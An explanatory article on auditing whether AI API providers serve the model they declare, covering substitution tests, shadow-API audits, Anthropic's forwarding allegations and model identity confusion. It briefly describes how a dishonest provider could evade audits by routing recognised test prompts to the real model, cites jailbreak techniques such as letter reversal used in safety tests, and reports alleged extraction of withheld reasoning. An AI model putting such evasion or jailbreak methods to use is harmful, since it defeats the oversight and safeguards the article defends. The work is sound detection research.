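# Checking that a deployed AI system uses the model it declares: audits of model substitution and undeclared external calls

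## What does a provider declare, and what counts as a substitution?

Model substitution means answering requests for a named AI model with something other than that model, without telling the customer. It is possible because most people use large language models over a network. They send a prompt to a company's servers and receive text and a bill, but cannot see what runs on those servers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formally stated the problem in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, and researchers have since proposed many ways to audit such services, or check them from the outside.

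A deployed system can also make outbound calls (network requests to other services) that its provider has never mentioned, so users may not know where their prompts go. Forwarding combines model substitution with an undeclared call, because a company passes a user's live request to another company's model and returns the answer.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool to fix a failing test. The tool is a harness, which is the software that turns a model into an agent by collecting files, running commands and keeping track of the conversation. The harness puts her instruction, the relevant files and the name of a model into a request, then sends it to an endpoint, a single network address where one provider serves one named model. She can inspect every step up to this point if the harness runs on her own computer, but she sees only what she typed if it runs on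 the provider's servers.

One instruction may also trigger several requests. Nous Research's *provider routing*, a documentation page for its Hermes agent, explains how users can restrict which companies handle the main conversation. Hermes handles side tasks separately, such as compressing the history or generating a title, so a restriction on the conversation does not necessarily cover them.

The request often goes next to a reseller, an intermediary that sells access to other companies' models. (Researchers call an unauthorised reseller a shadow API; an API is the interface through which programs use a service.) OpenRouter is a reseller that takes a request for a named model and routes it to a host that runs the model. By default, it spreads requests across hosts and favours low prices, according to its *provider routing* guide, so requests for one model can run on several companies' machines.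 Customers can narrow the choice with documented settings that include lists of permitted hosts, a ban on hosts that may store data, and a filter for numerical precision. These filters depend on what OpenRouter knows about its hosts, and Pydantic, a maker of programming tools, lists "unknown" among the levels for the precision filter.

The host runs the model on the request using its weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine its behaviour. The host's software may first put a system prompt before the user's text. This prompt gives standing instructions about tone, tools or forbidden subjects, and the user usually cannot see it. The software then splits all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models as 128,256 tokens. At each step, the model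 assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The sampling temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence of substitution, and an auditor usually has to compare distributions of answers.

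The host also chooses how precisely to store the weights. Quantisation reduces their numerical precision, for instance from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4, to save memory and money. The quantised model behaves much like the original, though its probabilities shift a little.

The programmer receives an answer, a token count for billing and usually a field with a model name. The provider's software writes all of these. She cannot see the weights, their precision or the system prompt, and she cannot tell whether the host ran a model at all or sent her files to someone else.

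### Three declarations and who could check them

A provider makes up to three separate declarations about a request, and it can be honest about one while misleading the customer about another.

The best-known declaration is the model's identity, meaning the model, version and precision that the provider says is answering. To check it, an auditor normally needs a reference copy, which is a trusted instance of the same model whose answers can be compared with the endpoint's. Anyone with enough hardware can make one if the developer has published the weights. For closed models, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, use the developer's official endpoint as the reference when they audit resellers. This leaves no independent reference for checking the official endpoint itself. An outsider can still compare that endpoint with its own past behaviour, as Gao and colleagues propose, and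 detect a change without learning what the model originally was.

Providers also declare how much computing they used. Customers commonly pay per token, and *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues) treats padding a response with meaningless tokens as a form of dishonesty distinct from swapping the model. A customer can count the tokens in the text she receives if she has the right tokeniser. But many models also write intermediate reasoning that the provider charges for and withholds, and only the provider has the full record of those tokens.

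The remaining declaration names the outside services that receive data. A customer can watch traffic leaving her own machine, but only the provider, whoever runs its network, and the company receiving the calls can see calls from the provider's servers. The best-known accusation came from a company on the receiving end. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had forwarded customers' requests to its Claude models, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Intermediaries may know little more than customers do. OpenRouter's *provider routing* guide says the labels describing each host's data policy are "not a definitive source".

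### The kinds of substitute

Researchers build substitutions to test auditing methods, and these make a fair list of the kinds of substitution. Most of the examples below come from *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies coding agents, and *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026), which studies endpoints that return only text.

| Substitute | Example |
|---|---|
| Smaller model of the same family | Qwen3.8-Flash in place of Qwen3.8-27B (*API-TAIL*) |
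| Quantised copy | The 4-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B in place of the original (Lu and colleagues) |
| Another version | The older Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B (*API-TAIL*) |
| Another family | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in place of Gemma-4-31B-it (*API-TAIL*) |
| Fine-tuned or edited variant | A copy of the declared model with its tendency to refuse requests removed (Lu and colleagues) |
| Blend of weights | A weighted average of the declared model's weights and a sibling's (Lu and colleagues) |
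| A rival's stronger model | Claude answering users of Moonshot's Kimi, as Anthropic alleges (Free Press Journal) |
| Mixture over requests | Any substitute answering 5, 10 or 25 percent of requests (*API-TAIL*) |

In nearly all of these substitutions, the provider saves money and the customer gets a weaker model, or at best an equal one. If the provider instead uses a rival's stronger model, the answers may improve. An auditor who looks only for a drop in quality would then find nothing wrong, even though the customer's data has gone to a company she did not choose.

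The quantised copy is the hardest entry to classify, because researchers disagree about how much quantisation counts as substitution. Gao and colleagues take full-precision weights as the reference and count even 16-bit copies as distortions that a test should try to detect. Lu and colleagues accept official 8-bit releases as legitimate versions of two of their models but treat the 4-bit release as a substitute. *API-TAIL* groups endpoints that advertise 16-bit or 8-bit weights, or state no precision, with the ordinary honest ones, and puts 4-bit endpoints in a separate group. The same 8-bit endpoint could therefore pass one audit and fail another. Making precision part of the declaration would settle the dispute, but not all providers state it.

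### Fraud, rerouting, faults and disclosure

Testing a system's answers can show that they don't match the declared model, but not why. The clearest case of substitution is fraud, where a provider bills for the declared model and knowingly serves something cheaper. Cai and colleagues also consider providers that reroute requests to another model when demand is high. A provider may do this to keep the service running, but if it doesn't tell the customer, it still counts as substitution because she doesn't receive what she paid for.

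A serving fault differs from a substitution because the host is still running the declared model. For example, a host can load the right weights but implement a sampling setting wrongly, which distorts the answers. The effect can be large. Gao and colleagues found some implementations of Llama models further from Meta's reference weights than an entirely different model would have been. An auditor who finds a mismatch of that size has grounds to ask the provider for an explanation, but not yet to allege fraud.

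Routing that the provider discloses falls outside the definition, although it can be hard to say how much disclosure is enough. In early 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex moved requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, when automated monitors detected signs of suspicious hacking activity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes how users could notice this from a message in the product or the model field in the response logs. The message was introduced only after rerouting had begun. When rerouting was already under way, an announcement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, still described notices as planned. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, they came first to an alpha version of the command-line tool, with other versions to follow within days. Meanwhile, a paying user who found the tool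 slower and oddly different switched on its logs and read "gpt-5.2" there, as he reported on the Hacker News forum in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log entry was correct, but few people open the logs, so it disclosed little. For programs that call the model directly, the policy quoted in the OpenAI thread was to return an error, which interrupts the work but leaves no doubt about which model answered.

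Disclosure also matters for the forwarding allegations. According to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

### The formal problem

Cai and colleagues turn the question into a comparison of probability distributions. Write D(y | x) for the probability that the declared model gives answer y to prompt x, and E(y | x) for the probability that the endpoint gives it. The null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, is that the provider is honest:

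H₀: E(y | x) = D(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y.

The alternative, H₁, is that the two distributions differ for at least one prompt. Partial substitution fits the same scheme. If S is the substitute's distribution and ρ the substitution rate, the share of requests that the substitute answers, then

E(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · D(y | x) + ρ · S(y | x).

(Cai and colleagues write p for the declared model's share, so ρ = 1 − p.) Subtracting D from both sides gives E − D = ρ · (S − D). Every difference between the endpoint and the declared model therefore shrinks in proportion to ρ, which makes low rates hard to detect. If a test measures a squared distance between distributions, like the one Gao and colleagues recommend, its signal shrinks with ρ², so a 10 percent rate produces a hundredth of the signal of full substitution. A small sample may also contain no answers from the substitute.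 At a 5 percent rate, the chance of this in twenty requests is about 36 percent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of resellers, accordingly treats estimating the rate as a separate task from detecting full substitution.

The formula with a constant ρ assumes that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to another model. In practice, routing can depend on the content of the request, as in Codex, or on the customer or the time of day. The rate then varies with x, and an auditor whose prompts never trigger the switch will measure a rate of zero no matter how many she sends.

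Honest providers create a further difficulty. They choose temperatures, add system prompts and switch reasoning modes, and each choice changes E without changing the weights. *API-TAIL* reports that one model developer's own endpoint applies a setting that discourages repeated words. Lu and colleagues therefore make the permitted configurations part of the claim. In place of one distribution D they use a finite set G of configurations, each fixing the sampling settings, reasoning mode, system prompt and numerical format, and the null hypothesis becomes:

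H₀: there is one configuration g in G for which E(y | x) = D_g(y | x), for every x and y.

Statisticians call this a composite null. Suppose the auditor instead tests against a single reference configuration, and an honest provider uses a different permitted one. Lu and colleagues prove that if the test can eventually tell the two apart, the probability of a false accusation approaches one as the number of observations grows. The drawback of a composite null is that each configuration added to G gives a dishonest provider one more distribution that could mask a substitution.

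Cai and colleagues set four requirements for a test. It should be accurate, with a low false positive rate (how often it accuses an honest provider) and high power (how often it detects a real substitution). An auditor who accepts a 5 percent false positive rate and checks a hundred honest endpoints should expect to accuse about five of them. The test should also need few queries, because queries cost money and a sudden burst of them may alert the provider. It should be robust against a provider who tries to evade it, for example by recognising audit prompts and sending only those to the declared model. It should also be general enough to work across models and kinds of substitute that the auditor did not anticipate. These requirements conflict. A test that never flags anybody has a perfect false positive rate but no power, so *API-TAIL* compares power only among methods that keep the false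 positive rate below a fixed limit.

### What an auditor can get hold of

How far anyone can meet these demands depends on their access. At the lowest level, ordinary users see only the model's answer, and sometimes not even its full text. Wang and colleagues point out that some services for agents return only the structured instruction to call a tool. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) covers an even more restricted case, in which the auditor works after the fact from summaries of the model's reasoning and has no control over prompts or sampling.

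Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These carry far more information per request than text does, but the provider decides whether to release them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that in most cases users do not get the scores needed to compute them.

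Beyond this, the provider has to cooperate actively. It can supply a proof, a mathematical record that lets others verify that an answer was computed with particular weights. Or it can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The hardware then signs an attestation, a statement of which code and data it loaded. Network logs record which addresses a system contacted and how much data it sent. They help identify who received data but provide little evidence about which model produced an answer.

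Researchers disagree about which auditing methods to pursue. The later abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods fundamentally unreliable and recommends trusted hardware. Lu and colleagues argue that external auditing is currently the only feasible option for users of coding agents, who can get neither the provider's cooperation nor the weights. Both can be right, because the stronger evidence has to come from the suspected provider, and a customer who cannot compel the provider to supply it can only examine the model's answers.

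## Which cases are known, and what harm can they do?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) contains the most detailed allegations of forwarding. Anthropic does not allow access to its Claude models from China. It says seven Chinese companies used Claude's outputs to train their own models, and that such companies generally get access through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. Three of the seven, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, allegedly sent their own customers' conversations to Claude.

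### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi

According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed the answers to people who thought they were using its Kimi models. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests, the vast majority to its Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The accounts averaged only five or six requests a day each, so a typical account would not have stood out by its volume.

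According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent requests to Claude, despite having a model of its own, because it wanted training data. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It also wanted Claude's intermediate reasoning, which Anthropic withholds. Claude's response contains only a coded reference, which Anthropic's software uses to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

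DeepSeek's software allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified certain coding harnesses, including OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, and tagged the users. It then allegedly relayed selected users' requests to Opus. If this is right, an auditor who sent test questions directly to DeepSeek's endpoint could have received answers from DeepSeek's own model every time. To reach Opus, she would have had to send her questions through one of the targeted harnesses, and even then DeepSeek might not have selected her.

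Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly recorded customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that customers received Claude's answers instead of MiMo's, so this is an undeclared transfer of customer data rather than substitution or forwarding. No test of MiMo's answers could have revealed it. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract developers whose sessions it could use.

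Press reports have often confused the number of forwarded requests with the much larger totals for distillation. For example, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims They Route Requests* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek as user inputs, whereas Anthropic uses them for the size of each company's whole distillation campaign.

| Company | Customer requests forwarded live | All exchanges attributed to the campaign |
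|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No separate count | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | None found | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |

Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests are about 1.3 percent of its total. This count is a minimum, because Anthropic presents the ten days as one instance and gives no overall figure. Calculating the substitution rate for Kimi's customers would also require knowing how many requests Kimi received in those ten days.

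Two other published totals are less closely related to forwarding. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds up the volumes Anthropic gives for five of the seven companies and gets roughly 190 million exchanges. But Alibaba accounts for more than 151 million of them, and Anthropic does not accuse it of forwarding customers' requests. The second total comes from earlier accusations, in February, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled Anthropic's models. Those accusations involved 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

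### How strong is Anthropic's evidence?

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, which gives it a motive to exaggerate. But it bases its accusations on its own logs, which are better evidence than any outsider has. That evidence is stronger for some of its claims than for others.

Anthropic can directly observe the requests, including what they contained and which accounts sent them. It has to infer that Moonshot controlled those accounts, and says it did so with high confidence. But its description of the campaigns doesn't include enough data for an outsider to repeat the analysis.

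Anthropic's logs don't directly record what Moonshot's customers saw on their screens, but they could still contain good evidence of it, because a request in a continuing conversation normally includes the earlier messages. If a customer responds to something Claude wrote, the customer must have received it. If a coding harness returns the result of a command that Claude issued, someone's machine must have run the command. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it relied on such signs, but it distinguishes Xiaomi's replayed sessions from answers shown to customers, which suggests that it looked for the difference.

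The evidence that Moonshot and DeepSeek hid the forwarding of requests is weaker than the evidence that they forwarded them. Anthropic writes that Moonshot forwarded requests "silently" and that one affected user "had no way of knowing", but it also admits that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. It is also inconsistent about DeepSeek, saying in one sentence that DeepSeek did not inform customers and in the next that they were "likely" unaware. The companies' contracts, customer notices and server logs could help settle both allegations.

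Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, but that denial doesn't address whether the companies forwarded customers' requests.

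China's internet regulator seems to have taken the allegations seriously. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies. One of the article's reporters wrote in a post, quoted by Stan, that the regulator had summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on these two. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which summarises The Information's article, reported that officials visited their offices to interview executives and staff. Beijing reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had reached the United States.

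The inquiry does not confirm Anthropic's account. All the coverage goes back to a single article with anonymous sources, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified it. When she wrote, the inquiry was still open, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. Dellinger suggests the inquiry may have been a goodwill gesture before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The inquiry is also reportedly about data leaving the country, so the regulator could reach a conclusion without deciding whether customers knew which model had answered them.

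### An audit of three resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from the customer's side. It studies shadow APIs, which it defines as services that give access to proprietary models in regions where the developers don't offer it. These services sell access under their own credentials and don't document where they send requests. The definition excludes resellers such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

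The researchers looked for such services in papers accepted in 2024 by two major conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among the 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that used commercial model APIs, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the network addresses of these shadow APIs, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

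The study closely tested three services, labelled A, E and H, chosen because they were popular, publicly accessible and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each sold the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints to audit. The study ran from September to December 2025 and used the developers' official endpoints as references.

All 24 endpoints were tested on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. On average, service E scored 2.64 percentage points below the official endpoints, service H 6.46 points below, and service A 9.81 points below. The gaps were much larger for models that reason at length before answering. On AIME, service A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below Google's, and its DeepSeek-Reasoner scored almost 39 points below DeepSeek's.

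The researchers also gave three of the models medical and legal questions. Through Google's official endpoint, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent of the medical questions correctly, but the versions sold by the three services answered only about 37 percent correctly. On the legal questions, those versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official endpoint.

The fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models, identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, so they may not have replaced it with a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited to save money, but they couldn't test this. If they are right, the study's most striking result is evidence of an undisclosed setting rather than a substituted model. Customers would have received the model they asked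 for, but with many more wrong medical answers than its published scores led them to expect.

To compare safety, the researchers sent harmful requests from two standard collections, disguised with four known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Another model scored the answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. The resellers' versions scored higher than the official models in some tests and lower in others. Service A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 on one test and 0.05 on another, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for OpenAI's. The ratios are large, but the scores are all very small. The bigger absolute differences made the resellers look safer. Under an attack that disguises a request by reversing its letters, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on one collection, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67.

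A lower score may mean that a model has stronger safeguards, or that it has been weakened and fails to decode the reversed letters, which it must do before it can comply. In either case, someone who tested the reseller's version would have underestimated how vulnerable Google's model was to this attack.

### Which models were the resellers running?

In the fingerprint test, 11 of the 24 endpoints did not match their declared model. Three more matched it, but their results were unusually far from the official endpoint's.

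| Declared model | Closest match, by service |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B (A and E) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B (H), GPT-4o (A) |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 (H) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash (A and E) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B (H), another DeepSeek-V3 release (A) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |

Some of these mismatches are stronger evidence of fraud than others. In four of them, the closest match is a larger or newer model from the same family as the declared one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to cut costs has little reason to make that switch, and the test may have confused two similar models. The mismatches between DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary one fit a cost-cutting motive better, and service A's supposed reasoning model also did badly at mathematics.

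The GPT-5 result is harder to interpret. The endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than expected and suggest that a substitute can sometimes keep up with the declared model on standard tests. But a model that small is very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A better explanation may be that neither endpoint behaved like the official GPT-5 and that GLM-4-9B was merely the nearest entry in the researchers' library. The distances measured for both endpoints support this explanation, since they were well above the official endpoint's distance from its own fingerprint.

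The most plausible substitution is probably service H's GPT-4o-mini, which matched Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran Qwen themselves, it scored 42.93 percent on the science questions, against 44.61 percent for the official GPT-4o-mini, and 3.33 percent on the mathematics problems, against 14.44 percent. A customer who checked only the science score would have noticed almost no difference. Service H charged 9 percent more than OpenAI for this endpoint.

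The researchers also applied the equality test by Gao and colleagues, which checks whether two endpoints' answers come from the same distribution but does not identify the model. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. At the test's 5 percent significance level, chance would produce about three such results if every endpoint had been faithful. This is strong evidence that many of the endpoints behaved differently from the official ones, but it does not show whether the cause was another model, a changed setting or a fault.

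To estimate error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three with a substitute model. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutes in 5 percent. The equality test wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 4.67 percent of trials and missed substitutes in 18.67 percent. These figures are encouraging, but the honest endpoints all ran the declared model with no other changes. A real reseller might add a system prompt or limit the reasoning, and the experiment didn't measure how often the tests would then flag it for substitution.

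The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It tested three of 17 services over a few months, so the 46 percent failure rate does not describe the whole market. The researchers found the services through academic code, so they may have missed those that businesses or hobbyists use. They could not see what any service was running, and an endpoint that passed every test could have changed the next day. The data also do not prove the study's claim that higher prices do not buy more faithful service, because the statistical model behind it has four explanatory variables and only 24 endpoints, too few to rule out a relationship.

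### Disputed models, disclosed switches and faults

An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to settle an accusation from a model's answers alone. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned Meta Llama model. Outside testers could not reproduce its advertised scores with the published weights, but a privately hosted version scored higher. Users then claimed that the hosted version was Claude, partly because it seemed to leave out the word "Claude" when asked to write it. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive supplied the training data and hosted the model, denied running another provider's model behind it. In a post-mortem the following month, he blamed some of the inflated scores on a bug in the evaluation code.

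The users' observations suggested that the hosted model was Claude, but there could have been an innocent explanation, because a model trained on text that Claude wrote can pick up its habits and even claim to be Claude. Published weights help in such a dispute because anyone can compare them with the hosted version. A mismatch would show that the hosted version differed from the published one, but identifying it as Claude would take further evidence.

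Companies also switch models openly, usually for safety reasons. In September 2025, some months before the rerouting in Codex, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. People who read the announcement knew that switching could happen, but not which of their messages it would affect. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that month, it instead let users choose whether to continue with the older Sonnet 4 if safety filters interrupted a conversation, so they knew which model was answering.

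Serving faults can also occur at a developer's own endpoints. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained why some users received worse answers from Claude during August and early September of that year. One bug sent requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions, and interfered with the choice of the most likely tokens.

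Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers could not verify this, but the post-mortem at least contained a specific technical explanation for what they had seen. Anthropic also admitted that its evaluations had not captured the deterioration users were reporting, which shows that a provider's own checks can miss such problems.

### Why substitution is a security problem

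The most immediate danger is that confidential data reaches a company the customer never chose. Anthropic says an engineer who used Kimi to build a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and live credentials from several companies. Another Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests that DeepSeek relayed allegedly contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic learned this by reading the requests, so a foreign company's staff could see material that the users believed they had given to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

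Coding agents make such leaks more likely because the harness automatically collects files, which may contain passwords. A customer who doesn't know that her data went anywhere unusual has no reason to change her passwords. Anthropic says that operators of proxy services often save customers' exchanges and sell them to AI developers, and it alleges that SenseTime used transcripts it had bought from such vendors. A customer's contract with the declared provider may give her little recourse against a proxy operator she has never heard of.

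Substitution also undermines safety testing. Suppose a hospital tests a model on medical questions, finds it accurate enough and then buys access through a reseller. The system its staff use could be much less accurate than the one it tested, as the fall from 84 to 37 percent in the shadow API study shows. Results from tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document may not carry over either. Even a stronger substitute is a problem, because it may have different weaknesses and nobody has tested it in the customer's setting.

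Researchers who use a shadow API may publish results that describe a different model from the one named in their paper. A safety researcher might report that an attack works against GPT-5-mini when it mainly works against the substitute, or miss an attack that would succeed on the official version. It is unclear how many of the 187 papers contain such errors, since using a shadow API doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Zhang and colleagues have notified the affected researchers but withheld the papers' titles to protect their reputations. That is understandable, as these researchers may well have been deceived, but it means readers can't tell which findings need checking. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rerunning 30 percent of the papers would cost between $115,000 and $140,000, though they chose that percentage only for illustration.

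Model substitution can mislead investigators when something goes wrong. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, her logs will name the declared model, and her engineers may repeat the request many times without reproducing the error, because another model made it. The substitute's developer may have a record, but under a fraudulent account that doesn't identify her. The developer also has trouble identifying users if it notices someone using its model to plan an attack. It can ban the account, but the account belongs to an intermediary, and the attacker may continue through another one. The ban can also affect innocent customers, whose requests may be sent to a different model in the middle of a project.

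Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the raw answers, the endpoint's address, the declared model, response times and token counts. They also recommend repeating a small set of test questions every day or every few thousand requests. These records can help investigators find out when an endpoint changed, but investigators would still need the provider's routing logs to learn which company received a particular request.

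## Can the model, or the provider's label, be believed?

The easiest check is to ask the system which model it is, but the reply is weak evidence because a language model cannot look up its own name. It generates the reply token by token, like any other text.

### Where a model gets its name

Developers first train a model on text that comes largely from the web and includes many conversations with ChatGPT and other well-known systems. Without further training, the model may well give one of their names as its own. Developers usually correct this in later training, with examples that contain the right name. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) mainly blame poor work at this later stage when a model identifies itself as a different one, which they call identity confusion. The host can also override the training with a system prompt, which can put any name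 at the top of the text the model receives.

An honest provider's model can therefore claim to be a different model. Li and colleagues list several cases that users had noticed. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. The text used to train GPT-4 probably contained a lot about GPT-3 and very little about GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. A customer could still have mistaken GPT-4's answer for proof that OpenAI was serving an older model.

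A substitute can easily give the declared model's name. A quantised copy has had the same identity training as the original, and a smaller model from the same family has usually had similar training, so both give the family name correctly. A model trained on the declared model's answers may have learned that model's name from them. The provider can make an unrelated substitute give the name by adding a single line to the system prompt.

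### The identity-prompting experiment

Cai and colleagues measured how much an auditor can learn by asking a model what it is. They took four open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, along with an 8-bit copy of each, and asked every version identity questions 500 times. They searched the replies for the names of model families and developers, and found those names but nothing more specific. When asked directly about its size or precision, a model answered correctly less than 5 percent of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. So asking cannot expose a quantised copy or a smaller model from the same family, the two substitutes that a provider can most easily pass off as the declared model.

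The researchers also gave the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a false system prompt: "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." All three then identified themselves correctly much less often. The prompt sometimes failed, and one reply was "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI". A false identity may also affect answers to unrelated questions. Cai and colleagues therefore think quantisation is the safer substitution for a dishonest provider, because a quantised copy doesn't need a false identity.

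A false name is much less effective at hiding a model from an auditor who compares its other answers (see the next section). In *Forty Questions* (2026), a system prompt that introduced the model as "Ava" made identification from one-word answers only 9 to 16 percentage points less accurate.

Identity questions are also short and predictable, so a provider that routes suspected audit prompts to the declared model can easily recognise them.

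### How often do models misidentify themselves?

Li and colleagues found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) later found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named different developers depending on how the researchers asked. The two studies used different models and questions, so their similar rates don't show that the problem has remained equally common since 2024.

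Li and colleagues also compared the confused models' answers with those of the models they named. The answers differed considerably, and they concluded that the confused models were hallucinating rather than copying. This is decent evidence that the providers weren't secretly serving the rival models, but weaker evidence about how the confused models were trained, because a model can learn a rival's name from a modest number of the rival's answers and still write quite differently.

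The rates are much higher when researchers try to provoke mistakes. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 recent models with indirect questions, such as asking the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". If the model evaded the question, an AI interviewer followed up to three times. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from zero to 82 percent. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest share, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were at or near zero. The false claims most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

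A customer can't use these figures to estimate how often a model will answer a plain question wrongly, because Krishna and Jain expected models to handle plain questions adequately. An AI judge gave all the final verdicts, and when the researchers checked some by hand, they found that it had separated direct claims from hedged ones inconsistently. They also reached the models through OpenRouter and assumed the declared names were correct, so if a substitute had correctly given its own name, they would have counted it as a confused model.

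Comparing versions is more informative. The rate fell from 61 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 11 percent for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened the identity training, but couldn't confirm it. An auditor who saw an endpoint's self-descriptions change this much might suspect a substitution when the provider had only moved to the next release.

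Reasoning seems to help models identify which model family they belong to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their APIs. None gave its exact name, but 314 of the 320 replies named the correct family. The study's non-reasoning models did not clearly recognize their own identity.
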